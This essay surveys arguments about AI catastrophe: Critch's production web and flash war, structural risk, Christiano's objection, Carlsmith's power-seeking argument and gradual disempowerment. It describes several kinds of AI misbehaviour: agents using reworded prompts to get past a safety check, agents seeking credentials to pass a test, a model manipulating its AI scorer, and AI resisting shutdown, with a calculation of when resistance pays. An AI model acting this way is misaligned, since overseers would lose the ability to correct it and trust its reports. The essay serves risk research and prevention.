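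OpenAI's agents copied and varied mailboxes on their message board, but this doesn't show that the more useful designs spread further. The trading experiments described earlier don't show selection either, because the same participants stay in the market throughout, so the programs learn but strategies don't replace one another. To test for selection, researchers could let programs go bankrupt and new entrants copy the survivors, then repeat the run with the copying assigned at random. AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that competition among companies already selects processes in this way, regardless of who carries them out.

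Arthur also counts the training of neural networks as selection. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers in small steps, and settings that produce large errors don't last. The comparison is loose, because his first condition requires random variation, while training calculates which adjustments reduce the error. He admits that his recipe may fit too many processes. An investigator loses little by treating training as learning and keeping "selection" for cases where variants compete to last or spread.

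### A pursued target or only a survivor

Selection can lead to goal pursuit in two ways. It can produce individuals that pursue a goal, as it produced William James's frog. It can also keep acting on a population, so that the population compensates for changes even though its members don't. When soot darkened the tree trunks around English factory towns, no moth changed colour, but dark moths became common. Pale moths became common again when the air got cleaner, so the population kept matching the trunks.

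A population can compensate in this way only if new variants keep appearing and the effect in question is what makes a variant last or spread. An investigator can check both conditions by blocking whatever currently produces the effect.

| What happened before | After someone blocks the current means |
|---|---|
| A filter removed some variants, and no new ones appear | Nothing replaces what is lost |
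| Selection shaped a fixed rule and then stopped | The rule continues unchanged or fails |
| Selection produced a system that corrects its own errors | That system finds another way, within its abilities |
| Selection for the effect continues | Other variants that produce the effect spread |
| Selection for something else continues | Variants spread whether or not they produce the effect |

The first two rows describe survivors. The third and fourth describe pursued targets, one belonging to an individual system and the other to a population. The effect in the last row is a by-product and may vanish.

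Populations can be slow to compensate for an intervention. Suppose a company bans the prompt that most of its agents use to get past a safety check, and 1% of the remaining prompts do the same thing in different words. If these prompts leave 1.5 times as many copies as the rest in each round, they make up 7% of the total after five rounds and more than half after twelve. An investigator who stopped after five rounds might well report that the ban had worked.

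The overheated office could be one of forty buildings a landlord owns. Every month, a program copies the settings of the building with the fewest complaints to several others. Two conflicting thermostats waste power, but they may also hold the temperature steady, so tenants rarely complain and the wasteful settings spread. Correcting them in one building achieves little, because the program may copy them back from another. If the landlord instead adds a building that is just as comfortable and uses half the power, the program will copy that one too, and the waste can decline. But if the electricity supplier runs the program and has it copy the building with the highest bill, the efficient settings will never spread, and after a ban on conflicting thermostats the program will copy a building that uses as much power in another way.

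## Placing processes that survive a change of participants

Suppose the overheated office gets a new building manager every year, and each one soon restores the wasteful settings. Tenants complain to the manager when they are cold, but another department pays the electricity bill. Anyone in the job has a reason to waste power, even though no manager wants to. By the tenth year it would be odd to call the waste an accident, since firing the manager doesn't stop it.

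Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) introduced a name for such cases. The essay describes ways AI could lead to human extinction without any single person, company or machine causing it.

His everyday example of a robust agent-agnostic process (RAAP) is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because the others keep going if something distracts one walker, and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who does what. Whoever is in front chooses the way, the rest follow, and they may swap places several times. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea, says "agent-agnostic" means that roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the outcome better than the particular people or firms in them.

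Critch adds that it can be easier to talk the whole group out of going to the restaurant than to talk one person out of it. Similarly, making one AI system safe or shutting down one company might achieve little, and might be harder than changing the conditions for everyone.

The example is slightly misleading, though, because the walkers all want to get there. If roadworks close the street, they will find another, so they are pursuing a goal together. Critch's main example is closer to the office, where the managers don't want the waste.

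### The production web

In the first version of this story, competing technology companies sell software that can manage staff and make business decisions, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they form a network that needs nothing from anyone else, which Critch calls the production web. It supplies people with plentiful, cheap goods, which makes it hard to prove in court that the companies do harm. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, production is locked in because the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. It continues until people run out of something they need to live, such as farmland, drinking water or oxygen.

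He then retells the story with changes.

| Version | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1a | Software automates management first and engineering later. Companies abandon banks as too slow. |
| 1b | Software automates engineering first and management later. |
| 1c | Banks automate to keep up. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. |
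| 1d | Automated organizations that trade in a digital currency build the web in little more than a year. |

The outcome is the same each time. Critch attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which he regards as a control loop that keeps the world on course towards faster production. The order in which managers and engineers lose their jobs makes no difference, because firms that still employ people in either role lose business to firms that don't.

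Automating engineers before managers is one of the easier tests, because many systems without a goal would still reach the same end, just as a marble rolls to the bottom of a bowl from either side. Version 1c is a harder test, because governments put an obstacle in the way and the companies get around it. But Critch invented both the obstacle and the detour, so the stories illustrate what he means by robustness without showing that a real economy has it. He also mentions research on cases where competition raised standards instead of lowering them.

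Critch offers an informal definition for readers who want to call a process that gets around obstacles an agent, but he advises against using it because he expects it to cause more confusion than it is worth. Under this definition, the boundary between the process and its surroundings cuts across the boundaries of the agents that carry it out, and the process tends to keep working when someone interferes with one of those agents.

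A bank run would probably qualify as a process that survives a change of participants. It involves only part of what each depositor does, and it continues if the bank stops one of them from withdrawing. In the game with thirty AI investors, a run could survive the loss of one investor but not of ten, so surviving the loss of one participant may only mean that the process had more participants than it needed.

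### The flash war and structural risk

In Critch's other main example, the "flash war", two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to destroy the other if attacked. Machines retaliate automatically in one version, while in the other people retaliate, following public orders to act on what the machines report. In both versions, one country's system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone.

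We could call this war an accident, and more reliable detectors would make it less likely. It also happens because each country deters threats with threats. Critch considers the two descriptions complementary, since each suggests a different remedy. Suppose each country's system has a 1% chance per year of a false alarm that starts a war. Over fifty years, the chance of war is 63%. Detectors with a tenth as many false alarms would reduce it to about 10%, and so would a treaty that delayed retaliation long enough for leaders to catch nine in ten false alarms. Both together would reduce it to about 1%.

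The standoff survives a change of participants because new leaders and machines would inherit the same threats, whereas the war itself is a cascade that happens once.

This is close to the idea of "structural risk", which Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) because people usually divide AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories direct attention to one careless engineer or one malicious user. A structural explanation assumes that changing one participant's behaviour would often leave the risk much the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

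One example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned the brake off. They were afraid that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

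*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* calls structural risk essentially the same idea as a RAAP. It recommends treating structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than as a separate category. However, incentives can lead to a single harmful decision, like the one at Uber, without sustaining any process afterwards. A RAAP also needs something that restores the process when a participant drops out. Critch remarks that Zwetsloot and Dafoe pay little attention to such control loops.

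### Christiano's objection

In the discussion that followed the essay, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano disputed the cause of the production web disaster. Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to try to do what their users intend. Christiano argued that the story could happen only if the companies' AI systems were badly misaligned, because the systems know how to serve their owners much better and don't do it. An aligned AI chief executive would spend the profits as shareholders wished, warn the board of the danger, and put as much effort into securing air and water as into building factories.

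Christiano agreed that competition makes firms produce and reinvest a lot, but he pointed out that it doesn't determine who gets the proceeds. He soon published a similar story in which every machine tries to make things look good to people in hindsight, and the machines corrupt the cameras and records that people rely on. He stressed that no machine in the story tries to help people but fails because of the others.

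Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. He described an automated chief executive that at first checks its decisions with the board. This slows the company, so the board tells it to stop. It may warn the board that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement.

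He also warned against treating "almost perfectly aligned" as "perfectly aligned", since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. The warning applies only if errors compound and nobody corrects them. If each decision preserves 99.99% of a company's alignment with its owners, 99% is left after 100 decisions and 37% after 10,000. If the board restored full alignment every 100 decisions, the loss would never exceed about 1%. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners happy at each step while drifting away from what they really want is a central example of misalignment.

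### Whether growth beats every other aim

Critch claimed more broadly that entities that use resources only to acquire more resources tend to outcompete those that care about something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Christiano thought they would win extremely slowly. He imagined someone who saves 95% of their income while the average is 99%, and estimated that this person's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold.

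If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is even smaller. The person's share falls by about 31%, but they are still about 6,900 times richer than at the start. Keeping people safe and comfortable would take only a small part of that wealth.

Critch was more worried about speed than about savings. Suppose two firms start out equal, but one consults people and grows by 10% a year, while the other doesn't and grows by 30%. The first firm's share of their combined output falls from 50% to 16% in ten years and 3% in twenty. If consulting people only reduced growth from 30% to 29%, its share after twenty years would still be 46%. The disagreement depends heavily on how much growth a firm gives up by keeping people in control, and neither man had measured that.

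Christiano also asked why companies devoted to production would cooperate better than the countries they came from. An American manufacturer that gave its know-how to Chinese rivals would lose business to one that sold it. Critch answered that automated companies could negotiate deals that benefited both sides. But companies that served their owners could make the same deals, so this doesn't explain why companies devoted to production would win. The production web may not require special cooperation, since ordinary trade could connect the companies, but it does require the proceeds to go into more production instead of to people.

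### What each firm would have to decide

AI systems that serve their users faithfully can still cause harm together. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes five agents that share 20 units of computing power. Each agent can request between 2 and 8 units and does its own task better with more. Five requests of 4 units would fit, but five requests of 5 would exceed the limit, and the server would reduce every agent's allocation.

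The same problem could arise with clean air. Suppose 1,000 firms can each save $1 million by polluting, and each firm's pollution does $10 million of damage, spread evenly over the firms' 1,000 owners. A firm's pollution does only $10,000 of damage to its own owner, so the owner comes out $990,000 ahead by polluting, whatever the other firms do. If they all pollute, each owner saves $1 million and suffers $10 million of damage.

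An AI that served its owner well would explain that polluting pays, and also that a rule binding everyone would be worth $9 million to the owner. For the production web to end in extinction, at least one of the following has to be true of enough firms:

1. The AI sees the danger and doesn't warn its owners or act on their behalf. This is the misalignment that Christiano described.
2. The AI warns them and they want to stop, but they can't agree on a rule or enforce it. This is closest to Critch's position in 2021.
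3. The AI warns them and they don't mind.

Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, thought the second case unlikely. A few governments control much of the world economy and most of the AI industry, and aligned advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else. He expected the response to resemble the avoidance of nuclear war more than the slow effort to limit climate change. He said this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers. Critch was less confident and put the chance that such a race would end in extinction this century at 10% or more.

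The flash war is harder to dismiss this way, because a false alarm leaves no time to negotiate. One participant described a version in which each side's AI serves its leaders faithfully but is bad at judging the risk of war. Shulman doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand such decisions to incompetent systems, and expected AI that powerful to forecast the danger reasonably well. The reply was that leaders might wrongly trust a system in war because it had done well at other things.

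Critch later put more weight on the third case. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he expects 1 to 10% of people to tolerate machines replacing humanity, whether from selfishness, short-sightedness or conviction, and to gain power as the economy automates. Their AI systems may obey them perfectly. He puts the chance of extinction through this gradual disempowerment at 50%, on top of a 35% chance that people lose control of one of the first very capable systems. These are personal estimates, based partly on conversations with colleagues.

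This version answers Christiano's objection, because the AI does what its users want. But it makes the process less agent-agnostic, since the outcome depends on what particular people want. It remains unclear why the other 90% or more would let them go ahead.

### Applying the earlier tests

The production web contains runaway loops. Companies reinvest their profits in faster production, which brings in more profit. In version 1d, each factory that builds factories produces five more a day until its resources run out. If resources never ran out, one factory would become more than a million in eight days. Cutting off the materials would stop this growth.

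Stopping one company would achieve little, because its rivals would take its customers. If every company paused for a year and restarted under the same rules, the race would resume, just as the price spiral between the two Amazon sellers would have resumed after a pause. Some companies might move abroad to avoid the pause, but they would do so for their own profit. None of this requires the web as a whole to have a goal.

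Selection could make the process harder to stop. Fast companies grow, and others copy their software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that developers, consumers and regulators also exert selection pressure, because their choices affect which AI models people use, copy or ban. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that competition between companies and between countries is already selecting for AI that is more autonomous and therefore more dangerous. If a government banned one kind of labour-saving software, another kind could spread in its place.

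Someone would have to change what is profitable to find out what this selection favours. If companies could use an equally fast and cheap method that kept people in charge, then in Critch's 2021 story they should adopt it as readily as any other, because nobody is trying to exclude people. In his 2024 version, some owners might still refuse it.

The 2021 production web therefore falls between a runaway loop and goal pursuit. It is more than a loop because selection can replace a blocked method with another. But selection favors fast, cheap production, so it excludes people only while they make production slower or more expensive. If people always do, the distinction won't improve the outcome, but it still suggests making human control cheaper or its absence more costly.

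Nobody can run these tests on a real production web yet. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), companies rarely design AI agents to coordinate with one another, and often only one agent in a system is active at a time. Researchers could start with a simulated economy, replace its companies one at a time to see whether automation continues, and then change the cost of keeping people in control.

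### Choosing a remedy

| Main cause | Remedy | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't do what its owners intend | Alignment research, and tests of whether AI reports bad news | Doesn't stop owners from harming one another |
| Owners can't escape competition alone | Binding rules, treaties and better ways to negotiate | Some may cheat or move elsewhere |
| Some owners accept the replacement of humanity | Laws that require human involvement, and support for industries that serve people | Those owners may gain enough power to block this |
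| Production feeds its own growth | Limits on land, energy and materials | Someone has to enforce the limits early enough |

Critch thinks it is valuable, and arguably necessary, both to change what individual systems want and to reduce competitive pressure. Christiano considered alignment research the easiest way to make progress, though he agreed that aligned systems wouldn't automatically be good at bargaining.

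Gilbert suggests that avoiding this kind of failure might require new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms. But Critch mentions antitrust law as one reason boards might fail to agree to slow down. A government could address both concerns by acting against monopolies while allowing rivals to make safety agreements.

The third remedy in the table is Critch's priority. He now works on AI for healthcare, which he groups with farming, education and entertainment as industries that serve people but not machines. He hopes that companies in these industries will have the money and the motive to lobby for human survival. This approach would use competition and profit to protect people, but it would work only if those industries kept enough economic power to influence governments.

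Some RAAPs are worth creating. Critch points to organizations with unusually good safety records, whose routines keep operations reliable even as staff change. The office could apply the same principle by charging the electricity bill to the manager's own budget, so that every new manager has a reason to correct the thermostats.

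## Deciding which kind an argument for catastrophic AI risk needs

The overheated office could end badly in at least three ways. Its control software might lock out an electrician who came to switch off the heating, because it couldn't hold its set temperature with the heating off. The wiring might overheat and burn the building down before anyone noticed. Or the landlord might rent one floor after another to a company that fills them with servers, until no other tenants are left. Only the lockout requires software with a goal. The fire requires no goal, and the loss of the tenants requires only a landlord who prefers the higher rent.

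Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe differ in the same way. Some are about a takeover by systems with goals, some about damage that spreads faster than anyone can respond, and some about people gradually losing their influence.

### Takeover by systems with goals

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the example of a robot built to play chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) explains that the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money for chess books and tutors. Its harmless goal therefore gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

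Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that most intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, which he calls instrumental convergence. These goals include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent and acquiring resources. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources to keep checking its count, as long as checking doesn't require it to give up anything it cares about.

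Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built a full argument on this idea. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and raised it to over 10% a year later. In a slightly simplified form, his argument runs:

1. Companies build very capable AI systems that make plans using a realistic model of the world, because such systems are useful.
2. Some of these systems have objectives that their designers didn't intend, because systems with the right objectives are harder to build than systems that merely look good enough to use.
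3. Power helps with almost any objective, so these systems seek it and resist correction.
4. People fail to stop them.
5. People permanently lose control of their future.

Instrumental convergence supports the third step, but it only gives an agent a reason to resist, and other reasons can outweigh it. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of reaching its objective if it keeps running and a 20% chance if people shut it down, since somebody else may finish the job. If it resists and loses, it has no chance. Resisting is then worthwhile only if it works more than about 22% of the time. Bostrom adds that the case for acquiring resources may be weaker for agents that compete with others of similar power, and that because software can copy itself, an agent may not mind losing one copy if another will pursue the same goal. Shutting down a single copy without trouble is therefore weak evidence about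 whether the system would resist.

Carlsmith distinguishes power-seeking from other faults in a system's objectives. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. This could do serious harm, but the AI isn't trying to gain control of more computers or to stop people from replacing it. A runaway feedback loop resembles a takeover even less than this example does.

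| Step | In a runaway loop |
|---|---|
| The system plans | Fails, because each part only reacts to the one before |
| It has the wrong objective | Fails, because the loop has no objective, however bad the result |
| It seeks power and resists correction | Fails, because extra resources may enlarge the loop but nothing looks for them |
| People fail to stop it | Possible, if it is fast enough |
| People permanently lose control | Possible, if nobody can undo the damage |

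In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a review of Carlsmith's work, Aschenbrenner (2021) objected that rivals would keep a dangerous AI in check, as they do with Amazon and China. He thought many AIs could take over only if they all failed in the same way and deceived people together.

Carlsmith replied that a takeover requires neither a single dominant AI nor cooperation among AIs. For example, several powerful AIs might each maximize clicks on a different website and hold one another in check indefinitely, but people who could no longer compete with any of them would still lose control. The AIs could also have similar faults without any contact, because nobody had worked out how to give such systems the right objectives. Carlsmith compared people's position to that of chimpanzees, who have little say in their future even though humans compete with one another. He admitted that intelligence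 alone may not explain this, since chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled what happened to them.

The takeover argument therefore relies on individual systems that pursue goals and doesn't require a collective goal. The OpenAI agents sought credentials and access in July 2026, apparently to pass a test. Their behavior is evidence for the third step, though they were far from taking over.

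### Damage faster than anyone can respond

A loop without a goal can cause a catastrophe if it spreads faster than people can respond, reaches something society can't do without, and does damage that remains after the loop stops.

Carlsmith thinks AI that doesn't seek power is less dangerous, because it can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and people would have time to notice and correct the problem. This reasoning is sound for most faults, but it fails if the system already controls something like nuclear missiles, or if people have no time to notice the problem.

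Small differences in response time can greatly affect how far a fault spreads. If a fault starts on one machine and the number of affected machines doubles every minute, it reaches about a million machines in 20 minutes. A team that stops it after 10 minutes limits it to about a thousand.

Many feedback loops stop when they use up what feeds them, but this can happen too late to prevent serious harm. Suppose each infected computer sends a worm to two others, chosen at random, before someone removes the worm and makes the computer immune. Once half of all computers have had the worm, each infected one passes it to only one new computer on average, so the outbreak starts to shrink. But by the time the outbreak ends, about 80% of computers have had the worm.

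| Loop | Faster than the response? | Far-reaching? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book prices on Amazon in 2011 | no, it took weeks | no | no |
| The market crash of May 2010 | largely | yes | mostly not, since prices soon recovered |
| A computer worm | often | sometimes | only if it destroys something that nobody can restore |
| A blackout spreading through a power grid | often | yes | power returns, but people may have died |
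| Automated nuclear retaliation | yes | yes | yes |

Darius and colleagues warn that a mistake in a power grid run by many AI systems could cause a blackout that brings a whole society to a halt. Engineers could probably restore the power, and whether the blackout was catastrophic would depend on how long that took.

Only nuclear retaliation clearly meets all three conditions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Such a threat is more convincing when nobody can call it off, so governments have a reason to remove the safeguard that could prevent a mistaken launch. A war between two such systems could start by accident, but it would be unstoppable partly because governments had chosen to make it so.

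Giving a person the power to intervene may not be enough. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system.

### Gradual loss of influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any sudden advance in AI and without any AI seeking power. Their reasoning is roughly as follows:

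1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions can't function without people's work and cooperation.
2. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people with AI.
3. People then have less money and less power to refuse, so the institutions drift away from what people want.
4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. For example, companies that profit from automation can lobby for laws that allow more of it.
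5. Eventually people can't reverse the process, and they may be unable to get what they need to live.

In the economy, people influence what firms produce mainly by spending their wages. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does most of the work, most of the money now spent on labour will go elsewhere unless governments redistribute it. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because people and firms stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace.

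Governments funded by taxes on their citizens' work have a reason to educate those citizens and listen to them. Governments also depend on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens, and profits from AI could have the same effect. The comparison with oil states is much better evidence for a loss of political influence than for the argument's last step, in which people can't get what they need to live.

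Culture is the least familiar part of the argument. Harmful ideologies have always needed living followers, which limits how much they can harm those followers, but AI systems could keep an ideology going without people. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour even in a model from another company.

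People might lose influence while getting richer. If their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold, their share of the economy falls to a fiftieth of what it was. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. If demand from AI companies also makes land and energy ten times as expensive, the doubled income buys a fifth as much of either as before, and the disempowerment is becoming absolute.

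Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people noticed this, they might not be able to stop it, because the companies and governments that benefit would use their growing power to shape laws and public opinion. They also don't expect institutions to keep one another in check, because one institution's influence over another can work against people as easily as for them. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence policy and public attitudes.

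*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. The objection is serious for the extreme version, since a society in which people can't afford food may struggle to keep building data centres. It matters less for relative disempowerment, in which most people could live comfortably throughout.

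Paul Christiano's objection to the production web applies here too, because AI that served people well would warn them and help them respond. Kulveit and colleagues reply that society could gradually get worse even if every AI did what its user asked. But they also propose AI delegates that would represent people's interests, so they evidently think faithful AI could help. The two sides disagree mainly about whether well-advised people could agree on rules and enforce them.

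The argument doesn't require the economy as a whole to have a goal. Kulveit and colleagues say that people and institutions following their own incentives are enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and says that no single agent causes it.

Firms have goals and will look for ways around rules that cost them money. Suppose AI can do a job for $20,000 a year and a person costs $50,000. A firm that evades a ban on using AI for that job saves $30,000 a year. If taxes and subsidies close the gap, it saves nothing, and a firm that cares only about profit has no reason to replace anyone. If people were still replaced at a loss, that would suggest somebody had another goal. In the most extreme scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, governments acquire a goal of their own and act to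 preserve their power whatever happens to their citizens.

### Unstable groups and groups with goals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond and others, treats runaway loops and collective goals as separate risks. It lists seven factors that can make groups of AI agents fail. One is "destabilising dynamics", in which systems that adapt to one another produce feedback loops, cycles or chaos. Another is "emergent agency", in which a group has goals or abilities that its members lack.

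The evidence for destabilising dynamics is much stronger, and includes the crash of 2010 and many mathematical results. For example, a single Q-learning program will settle on the best strategy under modest conditions, but several learning at once may cycle between strategies. Automated bidders can also undermine an auction designed to reward honest bids. In some models, chaos becomes normal as the number of agents grows, though Hammond and his co-authors knew of no such case among the most advanced AI systems. Most of this research uses small, abstract games.

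Emergent agency is the only one of the seven factors without a case study. The report compares groups of AI agents to termites, which build mounds although no single termite need have that goal, but it calls the discussion quite speculative. In one hypothetical example, a social network's moderation bots together shift users' political views, although each bot only tries to increase engagement or filter content. To test whether the group had a political goal, someone would have to reverse the shift without changing engagement and see whether the bots restored it.

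There is better evidence that combining models can produce new abilities. In one experiment, an attacker divided harmful programming tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one with few. Together they produced vulnerable code 43% of the time, compared with less than 3% for either model alone. But the attacker supplied the goal, so the experiment doesn't show a group of models acquiring one.

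The report came out in February 2025. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is closer to the missing case study, because some agents took over work that others had failed to do.

### What a crash can't prove

The 2010 crash shows that a group of simple trading programs can do something nobody intended, but it doesn't show that the group would defend the result. Prices rose after the five-second pause, and nothing forced them back down. Even a crash ten times as large would be no better evidence that the group had a goal, so the crash alone doesn't show that more capable programs could together take over the world.

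Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that a group of agents has a goal it would defend. If a crash is equally likely with or without such a goal, seeing a crash leaves the chance at 1%. Now suppose someone blocks the group's current method and the group finds another. If this is 20 times as likely for a group with such a goal as for a group without one, the chance rises to about 17%.

AI can also cause a catastrophe without a collective goal. In Critch's "flash war", a false alarm starts a war that nobody wanted, and it kills everyone. People could lose their influence to firms that each want only profit, and Carlsmith's click-maximizing AIs could take over while competing with one another. However, a remedy is more likely to last when there is no collective goal, because only participants who gain from the old outcome have a reason to restore it.

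### What each argument implies for prevention

Preventing a takeover means changing what AI systems pursue, what they can reach, or what they gain by resisting. In the earlier example, shutting down the agent left a 20% chance that somebody else would achieve its objective. If people promised to hand its work to a successor, and the agent believed this raised the chance to 80%, resisting would have to succeed 89% of the time to be worthwhile. Restricting the agent's access would make resistance less likely to succeed. Companies could also avoid building planning systems for work that simpler systems can do, though Carlsmith expects planning to be useful enough that many will build them anyway.

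Aschenbrenner suggested cutting off a rogue AI's computing power, by force if necessary. Carlsmith replied that training uses most of the computing power, so a trained AI may need only a small share to be dangerous. Controls on computing power would therefore work better before or during training than afterwards.

Another option is to have AI systems supervise one another, but the supervised systems can try to manipulate their supervisors. Hammond and his co-authors trained a small language model on 120 invented documents that mentioned ways to manipulate other models, then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. The model tried to manipulate the scorer in 4% of cases when told that another AI would score the reviews, and never when told that people would. It had learned the trick from the documents, so the 4% is weak evidence of how often ordinary models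 would try this.

Delays and limits can control fast feedback loops even if nobody knows how to give AI the right goals. The most important measure is to prevent automatic reactions from triggering irreversible actions. Hammond and his co-authors also suggest staggering updates to AI models, limiting how many agents can interact, and returning systems to earlier strategies when their behaviour crosses a threshold. A circuit breaker has to act before the irreversible step, and a person with a veto needs enough time and information to question the machine's decision. These measures are less reliable against an AI that plans, because it may learn where the limits are and stay just inside them.

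A circuit breaker wouldn't help against gradual loss of influence, which may never produce a sudden change to trigger it. Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and tracking how many major business decisions AI makes. They also suggest taxing AI revenue, subsidizing human participation and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because countries that give up its economic benefits may fall behind those that don't. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence.

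Some remedies could also make people more dependent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* emphasizes meeting people's needs after AI has taken their jobs. If a government did this with a monthly payment, people could afford food, but the government would have power over them and little need for their work. Giving them shares in AI companies might leave them less dependent, but ownership may not protect them for long. English aristocrats owned much of the country's land when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.
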